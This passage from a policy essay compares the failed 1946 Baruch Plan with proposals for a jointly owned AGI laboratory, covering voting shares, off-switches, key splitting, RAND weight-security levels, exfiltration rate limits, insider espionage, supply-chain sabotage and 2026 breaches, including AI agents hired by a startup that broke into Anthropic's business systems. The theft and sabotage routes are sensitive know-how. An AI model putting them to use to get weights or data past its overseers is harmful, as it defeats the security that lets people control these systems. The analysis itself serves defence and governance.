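According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants' report had proposed milder enforcement, through openness and cooperation and without immediate punishment. Baruch thought that was an illusion. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, an Australian diplomatic cable, quotes his warning: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

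Acheson, Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless. If a great power started building bombs in breach of the treaty, the agreement would collapse, and the other countries would be free to respond as they chose, including by going to war, however the Security Council voted. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was the central issue, and he found it hard to compromise afterwards.

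The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty coming into force. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have disarmed in return for a promise. Historians doubt that Moscow expected anyone to accept this. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and the foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

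In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan and none against. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto, because the plan could not work unless it covered Soviet uranium, factories and scientists. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 post on its lessons for AI, treats that test as the end of any chance for a central atomic authority. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

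### Which causes of failure apply to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan failed for several reasons, any one of which might have been enough, and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Some of these reasons apply to AI almost unchanged.

One problem was the order of the steps. Handing over an industry takes years, and each stage leaves one side more exposed than the other. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch, he said, was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Many AI proposals begin with a register of advanced chips, the counterpart of the uranium survey. China would have to reveal how many chips it has, including any it smuggled in or made secretly, while American companies kept their models. A Chinese negotiator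 could object as *Pravda* did in 1946, when it asked why the Americans could go on making bombs during most of the transition.

Openness was another obstacle, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet programme. Inspectors in an AI data centre could likewise reveal its location and weak points, and they might also learn the developer's methods, which are worth stealing. Much depends on how far inspectors can check chips without seeing what runs on them, a technical question that nobody faced in 1946.

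Neither government wanted the plan enough to make it succeed. Stalin had committed the Soviet Union to building its own bomb by August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years and saw little reason to give up their lead. People in Washington joked that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. A government leading in AI could easily become just as confident, and it may lose more by giving up its lead. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which more capable AI stops being useful to a state.

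The greatest difference from 1946 is that private companies now own the leading AI systems, and their shareholders expect a return. The American government then owned the laboratories, the plants and the bombs, so it could offer to give them away. A government that wants to put AI under an international owner first has to buy the companies, hire them or force them to take part, and the 1946 plan gives no guidance on how to do this.

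Agreement is easier now in some ways, because the great powers trade with each other and know far more about each other than Washington and Moscow did. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Washington and Moscow might have found a fair bargain if they had been equally strong. If so, the best time for an agreement on AI is while neither side has a large lead. But AI has had no shock like Hiroshima to push governments towards an agreement.

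### "Intelsat for AGI"

The most detailed voting rules in the AI literature come from the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's proposal for a coalition led by democracies. He modelled it on Intelsat, which a group of countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. A country's votes in Intelsat depended on how much it had invested, and the United States began with a majority. MacAskill says the specifics of his proposal are almost certainly wrong, and he gives them so that people have something concrete to criticise.

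The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, so that China can more easily join later as an ordinary member. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project (the draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP). The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

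| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Other members, companies and individuals | 23% | Countries only |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |

Countries are in good standing if they train nothing above the limit without permission and do not attack members. They would share the 10% reserve for free, half of it divided equally and half by population. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. Even India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get only about 1% from the reserve, so it would have to buy more to get a seat.

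Ordinary questions need a simple majority, so the United States can settle them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These include which company gets the contract, what values the AI must follow, and when to deploy a model or release its weights. If every share carried a vote, the United States would have 52% and need almost 15 percentage points more. The eight other founders together would have 15%, which is just enough.

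But shares that companies buy carry no votes. If the count left out these shares, the other countries would lose influence as companies bought more of them. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone.

As a second safeguard against this, MacAskill's summary requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. The United States would therefore have to persuade five others, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves this rule out and mentions only two thirds of the vote share. That may be an oversight in what the note presents as work in progress, but if the treaty were adopted without the rule, the other eight founders' power over major decisions would depend only on their vote shares.

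The list of major decisions does not include starting a training run. A general safety policy for AI development would need two thirds of the votes, but after that an ordinary majority, which the United States would hold alone, could apparently decide on each run. This leaves an important decision to one member, in a laboratory meant to learn how to control AI before building anything stronger.

MacAskill gives the United States so much because it could otherwise go ahead alone. The other founders' bargaining power comes mainly from the supply chain. For instance, they could refuse to sell the United States chipmaking machines, or threaten to sell them to China. In return for joining, the United States would split the cost with the others, gain foreign talent and get chips first. The plan also calls for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that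 the project stays clearly ahead and can pause at dangerous moments without losing its lead. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. People who doubt that anyone will be ready to control it by then have good reason to reject that trade-off.

### Other ways to divide ownership

Goldstein and Salib base their proposal on the fact that an AI model, unlike a bomb, can be copied at almost no cost. If the United States and China both always had the best model, neither could use AI to dominate the other. Each could promise to share its best model, but either might hide a better one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the two governments merge a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and China's DeepSeek, and give the joint laboratory more money and computers than any rival. As long as it stays ahead of all others, both governments can be sure they have the best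 model.

The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since a country with 10,000 times more of it could run 10,000 times as many copies. Goldstein and Salib do not say who would run the laboratory or what would happen if the two owners disagreed. Two equal owners would presumably each have a veto, which would let either one stop a dangerous experiment but also block a safety measure it disliked.

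The equal split would be hard to verify, because each side would have to know roughly how many chips the other has in the whole country. That would require the kind of inspection that the consultants of 1946 wanted to avoid. Sharing would also not restrain what either country did with its copy. The two countries might stop racing to build AI and instead race to use it, for instance in weapons, from equal positions.

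The plan for deterrence by many sovereign states, mentioned in the last section, would spread the power to stop the work more widely than the power to direct it. The international organisation running the sites would at first use quick decision procedures like those of the European Coal and Steel Community, which managed those industries for six countries in the 1950s. The member states would share the off-switches.

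Giving every member state the power to shut down the laboratory makes both dangerous and useful work easier to stop. Suppose each of nine states has a 5% chance in any year of stopping the laboratory by mistake or to extract a concession. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one such stop in a year is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. A sensible rule might let any member stop the work for a few days but require a vote to keep it stopped. Restarting after a real alarm should probably require more agreement than extending a stop, because a wrong restart could do far more damage than a lost week of work.

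Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, has argued for doing without a new institution. In 2025 he proposed an "open global investment" model, in which private companies would continue to build AI under their own government's regulation, but people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Company law, stock exchanges and shareholder votes already exist and have been tested in many disputes, whereas an international laboratory would have to invent its rules while handling a dangerous technology. The model would spread profits more widely than control. Foreign shareholders could collect dividends but could not stop the host government from taking over the company, and countries without money to invest would get very little.

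### When the host takes over

The host government has police and soldiers at the gate, supplies the electricity and can prosecute the staff. It may not need force to restrict access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to withdraw them for a time. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned around the start of July. Anthropic is a private company, and a treaty might protect an international laboratory from a similar order. Still, the episode showed that a host government can cut off foreign users within days without giving them a vote.

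The 1946 remedy was to spread nuclear plants across countries. Forethought's plan does the same with data centres, placing half the computing power in the United States and half in the other founding countries. If the Americans seized their half, the other eight countries would together hold as much, but each would have only about 6% of the total on average, and they would have to act together against a single government. The 1946 remedy also relied on bombs being slow to make, whereas someone who seizes a data centre with the weights on its machines can start using the model the same day.

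To prevent this, MacAskill wants the weights encrypted and divided among the founders, with six of the nine needed to unlock them. A method published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979 can divide the key that unlocks the files. A computer picks a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and gives each country the polynomial's value at a different nonzero point. Any six of these values determine the polynomial and therefore the key. Five values leave every possible key equally likely, so five countries together know no more about the key than one does. The United States could never lose a vote counted by shares, but it would have no special position here, since any six of the other eight countries could unlock the weights.

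The method protects stored files very well, but a model must be decrypted before it can run. In a working laboratory, the weights would be in the memory of thousands of chips for most of the day, and a government that seized the building during that time could copy them. To prevent this, the chips would have to decrypt the weights internally and stop anyone from extracting them, even someone with physical possession and plenty of time. MacAskill recommends splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

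Off-switches have a similar weakness. Forethought's plan would give all nine founding governments access to one, but the switch sends a signal to a machine on the host's territory, and soldiers can cut the cable. Chips that need regular new permission to keep running, like those in Aguirre's proposal, are better because cutting the cable stops them. A determined host might still defeat the mechanism after some months of work, but the delay would give the other members an unmistakable alarm and some time to respond, which is what the consultants of 1946 wanted.

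### More members, more leaks

Each new member makes the laboratory more legitimate, but also adds another government, another intelligence service and more staff with divided loyalties. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many states join MAGIC but few people into its most sensitive research, and MacAskill would begin with countries that already share secrets. These precautions are reasonable, but limiting membership to close allies does not guarantee security. Klaus Fuchs, who passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to Moscow, joined the project with the scientists from Britain, the United States' closest ally.

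Acheson's committee proposed instead to release knowledge in stages as the Authority took on each task. The facts needed to discuss the plan would come first, then most of the remaining science, then industrial methods, and finally the design of the bomb. The committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable country as much as one year in a five-year bomb programme, and thought this acceptable. An AI laboratory could phase in its members' access in the same way. The risk would be greater, because a year is a very long time in AI and one short technical idea may help a rival more than a detailed description of a factory.

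Excluding governments also creates risks. In 1946 the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned that any international controlling body would "in reality, probably" be American. A Chinese adviser could say the same with certainty of a project in which the United States holds 52% of the votes. A government that expects to remain outside has a strong incentive to steal the weights or build its own. MacAskill proposes offering such governments equity, cheap access to the models and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty, provided that they stay below the training limit. They might well accept while the laboratory is only slightly ahead. Once it is far ahead, they would have to rely on the promise, which the laboratory's owners could break at little risk to themselves.

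### One laboratory, too much power

An exclusive laboratory would put the world's most powerful technology under a single management. MacAskill's main defence is that each member of the coalition fears domination by the others and will therefore insist on checks, and that would-be dictators are rarer among the leaders of democracies than among leaders in general. The draft treaty also requires rules that stop the AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

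This is more reassuring before the laboratory builds AGI than afterwards. International bodies keep their promises partly because members can withhold money, staff and cooperation. AGI, as MacAskill defines it, can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, so whoever controls it needs far less cooperation. The treaty would be provisional, with a permanent settlement due by 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes first. By then the members might be negotiating with a partner that no longer needed them. It would be safer to agree on the permanent terms before the laboratory builds AGI, while the smaller members still have bargaining power.

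The consultants of 1946 worried about this too. They wanted the Authority to run only what was dangerous and to leave as much as possible to countries, universities and companies, so that the sacrifice required for security would not "seem too high". This is another argument for an AI laboratory that only studies how to control powerful systems and supplies no products, because a government that captured it would gain less. But the systems would still be worth capturing, and an exclusive laboratory would be the only place that had them.

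### The politics of 2026

Leading AI companies now say they want an international body, although not one that owns them. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's 8 June statement of its plans, Altman and Pachocki (2026) write that there should eventually be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects and reduce catastrophic risk, and that one of its goals should be to let the world slow frontier development when safety research needs time to catch up. Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, had made a similar statement the week before, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

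The OpenAI statement does not say who would own the organisation, how it would vote or whether a company could refuse its request to slow down. It also describes OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher, and says AI may be doing a significant share of the company's research by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki warn repeatedly against concentrated power and want many companies and countries to build AI, which is the opposite of an exclusive laboratory. Their organisation would coordinate companies that stay in private hands, making it closer to Bostrom's model than to the Atomic Development Authority.

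Altman made a more specific proposal in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, calling for a forum led by the United States that would set standards, assess risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE reported that he modelled it on aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 as a compromise, after the Baruch Plan for international ownership had failed. The forum would therefore start from that compromise and add American leadership. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution advised the G7 countries to accept the industry's help only if the resulting agreement could be enforced.

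By September OpenAI's position had hardened somewhat. *The AI policy window is open* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national rules and for compatible international standards on when development should slow down or stop. Such standards need no shared laboratory or transfer of property, so they are much easier to get than anything in MacAskill's treaty. But they also leave each government to enforce them on its own companies, so rivals would still suspect each other, and the consultants of 1946 thought no system of inspection could survive that suspicion.

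Any plan that includes China also has a staffing problem. Press reports since early 2025 have described the Chinese authorities advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, for fear they might give away secrets or face detention. Critics of a joint laboratory object that such advice would leave it without Chinese scientists, whatever share of the votes China had. To include them, Beijing would have to let its best people go abroad, and Washington would have to grant them visas and give them access to the most sensitive systems. A site in a neutral country would make this easier, though both governments would have to trust a third government with the weights. With two linked sites, one in each country, everyone could work at home, but each government would have a complete set of the weights on its own territory, where its police could seize them.

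## Protecting the models, the secrets and the staff

Nuclear weapons laboratories have guarded small, valuable items against spies and thieves for eighty years. Most designs for a joint AI laboratory use their methods, which have worked well against outsiders but much less well against disloyal scientists.

### How nuclear laboratories guard themselves

A weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos has several rings of protection. Staff with an ordinary badge can enter the outer areas. Secret documents lie behind further checks. Plutonium and enriched uranium lie behind double fences with motion sensors, cameras and armed guards, who search people on the way in and out.

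Anyone who works with weapon secrets needs a clearance. Investigators look into the person's finances, travel and foreign contacts, and interview people who know them. A cleared person still sees only what the job requires, because the laboratory divides its knowledge into compartments. People who handle weapons or large amounts of plutonium also go through the US Energy Department's Human Reliability Program. It requires a supervisor's report, a medical and psychological assessment, drug and alcohol tests and a review of the security file every year, because someone who was trustworthy when hired may since have fallen into debt, become addicted or developed a grievance.

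Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with the most dangerous material, and each person must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Staff also weigh and count the material regularly, as part of the accounting that safeguards depend on.

Most of these measures suit an AI laboratory. The two-person rule may work better there, since software can block the copying of a file until two people approve it with separate keys. Counting what is in storage would not reveal a theft, however, because copying a file leaves the original in place. In the 1990s a Los Alamos scientist copied weapons-simulation codes onto an open network and portable tapes, and the laboratory found out only years later. Prosecutors never showed that anyone else received the codes, and the scientist pleaded guilty to one charge of mishandling secrets.

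Guards and fences can fail too. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and painted slogans on the building that stores much of the country's enriched uranium. A camera that should have shown them had been broken for months, and the guards were used to false alarms.

### What the Manhattan Project kept secret

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project's 130,000 workers as evidence that secrets can be kept, but this evidence is weaker than the number suggests. Most of these people built and ran the huge plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and compartmentalization kept them from learning what the plants were for. They did not know the bomb's design, so they could not have given it away. A much smaller group, mostly at Los Alamos, knew the design, and several of its members were spies.

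Klaus Fuchs did the most damage. He was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British bomb project in 1941 and offered to help Soviet intelligence soon afterwards. He went to the United States with a group of British scientists at the end of 1943 and to Los Alamos the following August. In June 1945, six weeks before the first test explosion, he gave a courier in Santa Fe a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed only in January 1950, after American codebreakers read old Soviet messages.

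British security officers knew about reports of his communism and thought the risk acceptable. The Americans relied on British assurances and did not investigate him themselves. A joint laboratory could easily make the same mistake. International bodies that handle secrets, such as NATO, usually let each member state vet its own citizens, so one careless or dishonest government can expose everyone's secrets.

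Besides Fuchs, at least two others on the project gave secrets to the Soviets. Theodore Hall, a physicist hired at 18, approached them on his own initiative. David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on sketches of bomb parts. Soviet scientists could therefore check one account against another, and their first bomb, in 1949, was nearly a copy of the American design.

The Manhattan Project restricted information least at Los Alamos, where its most valuable secrets were held. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted scientists everywhere to know only what their own work required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted that scientists there talk freely with each other, and held a weekly meeting where they discussed each other's problems. This probably made the work faster, but it also gave Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, a broad view of the bomb's design. An AI laboratory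 would face the same choice, because the researchers who would gain most from talking to each other would also be the most useful to recruit as spies.

### Five levels of protection for model weights

The usual scale for AI security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The report draws on interviews with 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, ranging from guessing a password to bribery, planted job applicants and military takeover.

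| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access lists, a second login step besides the password |
| SL2 | Professionals trying easy targets | Weights only on servers, outside reviews of security |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware |
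| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

At SL5, the laboratory stores the model weights on a network with no outside connection. Guards supervise everyone who comes near the machines and regularly inspect the devices. Software and hardware come only from the laboratory itself or from extremely reliable suppliers, and a specialist team tries to find unknown flaws before an attacker does. The laboratory keeps no spare encryption keys, because they could be stolen, so nobody can recover a lost key. The model's response time must stay constant, because small variations can reveal information about its computation.

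SL5 also requires eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. If an attacker has an even chance of getting through each layer, one attack in four will get through two layers, and one in 256 will get through eight. In practice layers are rarely independent, since a bribed administrator may be able to switch off several of them.

Executives and staff with sensitive knowledge also get personal protection at SL5. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes a man accused of travelling to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company and throwing a petrol bomb at a house there in April.

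RAND says an SL3 system can "likely" stop its attackers, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this of an SL5 system. In 2024 the researchers judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Their specialists disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

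They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, while others thought such a low limit unnecessary or impractical. A simple calculation supports the stricter limit. If each person with access has an independent 0.5% chance of being a spy, a group of 500 has a 92% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰), and a group of 30 has a 14% chance. Vetting lowers the chance for each person, but cutting the group from 500 to 30 reduces the risk as much as making each member about 17 times less likely to be a spy.

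### Limiting how fast data can leave

Model weights are very large, which helps the defender because they take time to copy out over a network. The trillion-weight model in the introduction's example takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, the speed of an ordinary fast office connection, copying it takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit (10⁶ bits) per second, it takes about 185 days.

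The laboratory can therefore fit every outgoing line with hardware that cannot send data any faster, regardless of the commands it receives from software. A thief who has taken over every computer inside would still need half a year to send out the weights, and someone may notice in that time. The limit has to apply to the combined rate of all outgoing lines, since ten lines at 1 megabit per second each would cut the time to 18.5 days. A thief could also compress the weights from 16 bits to 4 bits each, at some loss of quality, and finish in 46 days on a single line.

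Researchers could work within such a limit more easily than companies can. One megabit per second carries about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) every second, far more than a few hundred scientists can read. A company with a million customers simultaneously receiving 50 tokens a second each needs about 1.6 gigabits per second. A thief could send the whole model through a channel that wide in under three hours. RAND's specialists disagreed sharply about limits of this kind. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. Much of that disagreement matters less for a laboratory without customers. Anthropic, which has many customers, announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data.

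A slow line does not stop someone from carrying data out on a disk. A person who takes a minute to walk through the gate with a 2-terabyte disk moves data at about 270 gigabits per second. Only searches, locked machines and the two-person rule help against that. A slow line also does not protect valuable ideas that can be described in a small file. It can send a thousand-word description of a new training method, about 6,000 bytes, in a twentieth of a second.

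*Securing AI Model Weights* did not cover the theft of ideas, which RAND addressed two years later in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. In that report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) list 44 ways to steal algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. They point out that these insights exist in code, notes, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. The specialists they consulted thought that even weak attackers could readily exploit talkative or disloyal employees.

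Laboratories have good reason to take the theft of algorithmic insights seriously. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms are estimated to have halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who steals two years of insights needs only about an eighth as much computing power. Theft from an exclusive laboratory would also weaken the compute threshold, because the thief could train a more capable model without exceeding it.

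### How far away SL5 is

The most detailed plan for reaching SL5 is a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written by a task force of engineers and security specialists. The task force includes decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The standard is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could then switch to it within six months of deciding to. It is meant to protect against an attacker with about 1,000 people, several years, a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of anything public.

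Their design has an isolated network containing an even more isolated part, the "weight enclave". Only machines in the enclave can read the weights, and they run only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. Hardware caps the data leaving the enclave. The rooms have no windows or wireless devices, and interlocking double doors prevent anyone from following a colleague in. An attacker nearby can reconstruct data from a computer's electromagnetic emissions, so shielded cabinets around the machines weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

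Under the draft standard, each enclave must fit in a single building, and two enclaves may not have a direct network connection, so large transfers between them must travel on encrypted disks. This is a serious restriction for a joint laboratory, because the plans to divide its computers among several countries, so that no host can seize everything, assume that the sites can work together. The sites could exchange finished models by courier but could hardly train one together. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the strongest states.

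Chips are not ready to protect model weights either. Weights have to be in readable form while a chip computes with them, so the chip must protect them from both the rest of the computer and anyone who opens the case. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely partly on a separate processor for this protection, and commercial designs do not try to withstand physical attack. Manufacturers have to build such protections in before production starts, which takes years.

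Only people with the highest of five clearance tiers could enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Keeping two people in one room for all 168 hours of the week would take more than eight full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and illness. Each of them would have to be vetted again every 13 months.

Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, doubts that companies will do all this on their own and, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to develop the missing technology. An international laboratory would probably depend on one member's national effort, and that member would then know the security system better than the others.

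Leading companies are far from SL5. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, a practice that RAND's scale rules out from SL2 upwards. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) write that American laboratories are "almost certainly" penetrated by Chinese intelligence. They interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers and intelligence officers. One researcher told them of a joke that their employer was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because China was probably spying on everything it did. Readers cannot check much of this, because the sources are anonymous and large parts of the text are blacked out. A former Israeli cyber operative told Harris and Harris that even SL5 as RAND describes it would be "really hard" to achieve.

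### Two breaches in October 2026

On 9 October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which relays the prosecutors' account, reports that staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room at the end of September. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors say that cameras showed the engineer near the room on several dates, although the engineer had no permission to enter it, and that staff later found a second recorder in the engineer's bag. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe the recorder was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. The charge has not been proven, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone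 had accessed model weights.

The rules for an SL5 room would have stopped this fairly easily, since they forbid microphones and require an escort for anyone without the highest clearance. But the standard applies them only to rooms with access to protected computers, and executives can discuss a training method anywhere. To protect ideas, a laboratory also has to sweep its meeting rooms for microphones, as carefully as it sweeps the rooms with protected computers.

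In the second incident, a security start-up called Cathedral set AI agents to look for a way into Anthropic's systems, and they found one in less than 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). They got in through flaws in another company's business software that Anthropic used. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), they reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off the access the same day, and that weights, source code and customers' conversations were untouched.

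Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking Anthropic's bug bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. The title of Tangermann's (2026) *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* links Cathedral to Musk, who owns a rival AI company. Both companies therefore had reasons to describe events in their own favour.

Most importantly, the separation between Anthropic's office systems and its models apparently held. But a spy could have used the stolen pay records and job offers to identify staff who might feel underpaid or want to leave, and the internal messages to learn who knows what. An intelligence service that wants to recruit another Fuchs would begin with a list like this. A joint laboratory should therefore guard its personnel files, which seem like ordinary office data, almost as well as its weights.

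### MAGIC and a centralised American project

The designs for a laboratory cover only part of what SL5 requires. Besides its air gap, MAGIC would have patrols, video surveillance, biometric locks and specialised encrypted hardware. Its scientists would work in compartments and accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They would face prison for revealing secrets and could not work on similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues would put the site in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

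Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has taken over the development of AGI, and proposes seven features to make this less dangerous:

- channels for reporting dangerous abilities quickly
- rules for pausing the work
- a board with binding authority
- internal audits and a separate team to monitor risk
- a division that follows rivals and prepares for crises
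- research on verifying international agreements
- limits on research done by AI itself

The crisis division would write plans for theft of the weights, threats of military action and an attempt by insiders to seize power. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for a critical message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A thief copying the model at 1 gigabit per second could copy it twice in nine and a half hours.

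| | MAGIC | Centralised project | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Air gap | Not among the seven features | Isolated network, hardware limit on outgoing data |
| Staff | Background checks, compartments, threat of prison | Dissent channel, protection for whistleblowers | Tiered vetting, two people present at all times |
| Suppliers | Tracks chips outside, no rule for its own parts | Not among the seven features | Tested parts from a few trusted suppliers |
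| After a theft | No plan | Plans written in advance | Incident response teams |

MAGIC resembles a weapons laboratory of the 1940s, with its guards, compartmentalised information and severe penalties. It does little to address risks from suppliers or to stop data leaving through permitted connections. Hastings-Woodhouse's project is strongest on what leaders do once security has failed, which SL5 covers in little detail. A joint laboratory needs both SL5's security measures and the project's plans for when security fails. MAGIC's threat of prison would also frighten people who want to report a danger, so it needs something like the 2025 proposal's dissent channel, which gives an anonymous scientist a representative to argue the case.

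### Suppliers and saboteurs

A laboratory can also be compromised through the equipment it buys. Harris and Harris give the example of a small chip on most server boards that checks temperature and voltage. It keeps working when the server is off, and it can read some of the most basic software on the machine. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of these chips, so an intelligence service that compromised its products could reach a large share of the world's data centres. Many transformers and other electrical parts come from China. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to the final installation, which no country can do at present.

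A joint laboratory with rival states among its owners could not agree on which suppliers to trust. The draft SL5 standard already requires two encryption devices in series on every link between buildings, each from a different manufacturer, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. If the laboratory bought one from the United States and the other from China, each government could trust at least one of them. There is no such easy solution for AI chips, because one company dominates their design and another their manufacture.

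Rivals may prefer to sabotage the laboratory rather than steal from it. Harris and Harris toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers, who thought that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take six months to a year. Harris and Harris write that simple additions would block the cheapest versions of this attack, but that nobody had thought of installing them.

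Isolating a network does not rule out sabotage either. The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, reached the isolated control systems of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on a portable drive, and by most estimates destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It also showed the operators normal readings while the machines were failing. An attacker could similarly corrupt an AI laboratory's research by slipping altered data into an experiment. This could make an unsafe control method look safe, and the laboratory might then recommend it worldwide. The draft SL5 standard requires laboratories to screen all incoming data for such tampering, but Thiergart and colleagues admit that no known method reliably catches a skilled attacker.

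Some strategists regard the threat of sabotage as useful. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let another gain a monopoly on superintelligence. Each would disrupt the other's project, at first with hidden cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could keep the peace if states build data centres far from cities and let each other see what happens inside. On this view, a laboratory that nobody could sabotage would be dangerous because its owners could race ahead without fear of attack.

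The argument supports a joint laboratory with all the great powers as members, since none of them would have much reason to attack it. A coalition that left out China would be the kind of project that Hendrycks and colleagues expect others to disrupt. Sabotage also does less harm under an effective worldwide ban on building such systems elsewhere, because half a year of repairs delays the research without giving a rival the lead.

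### Staff from rival states

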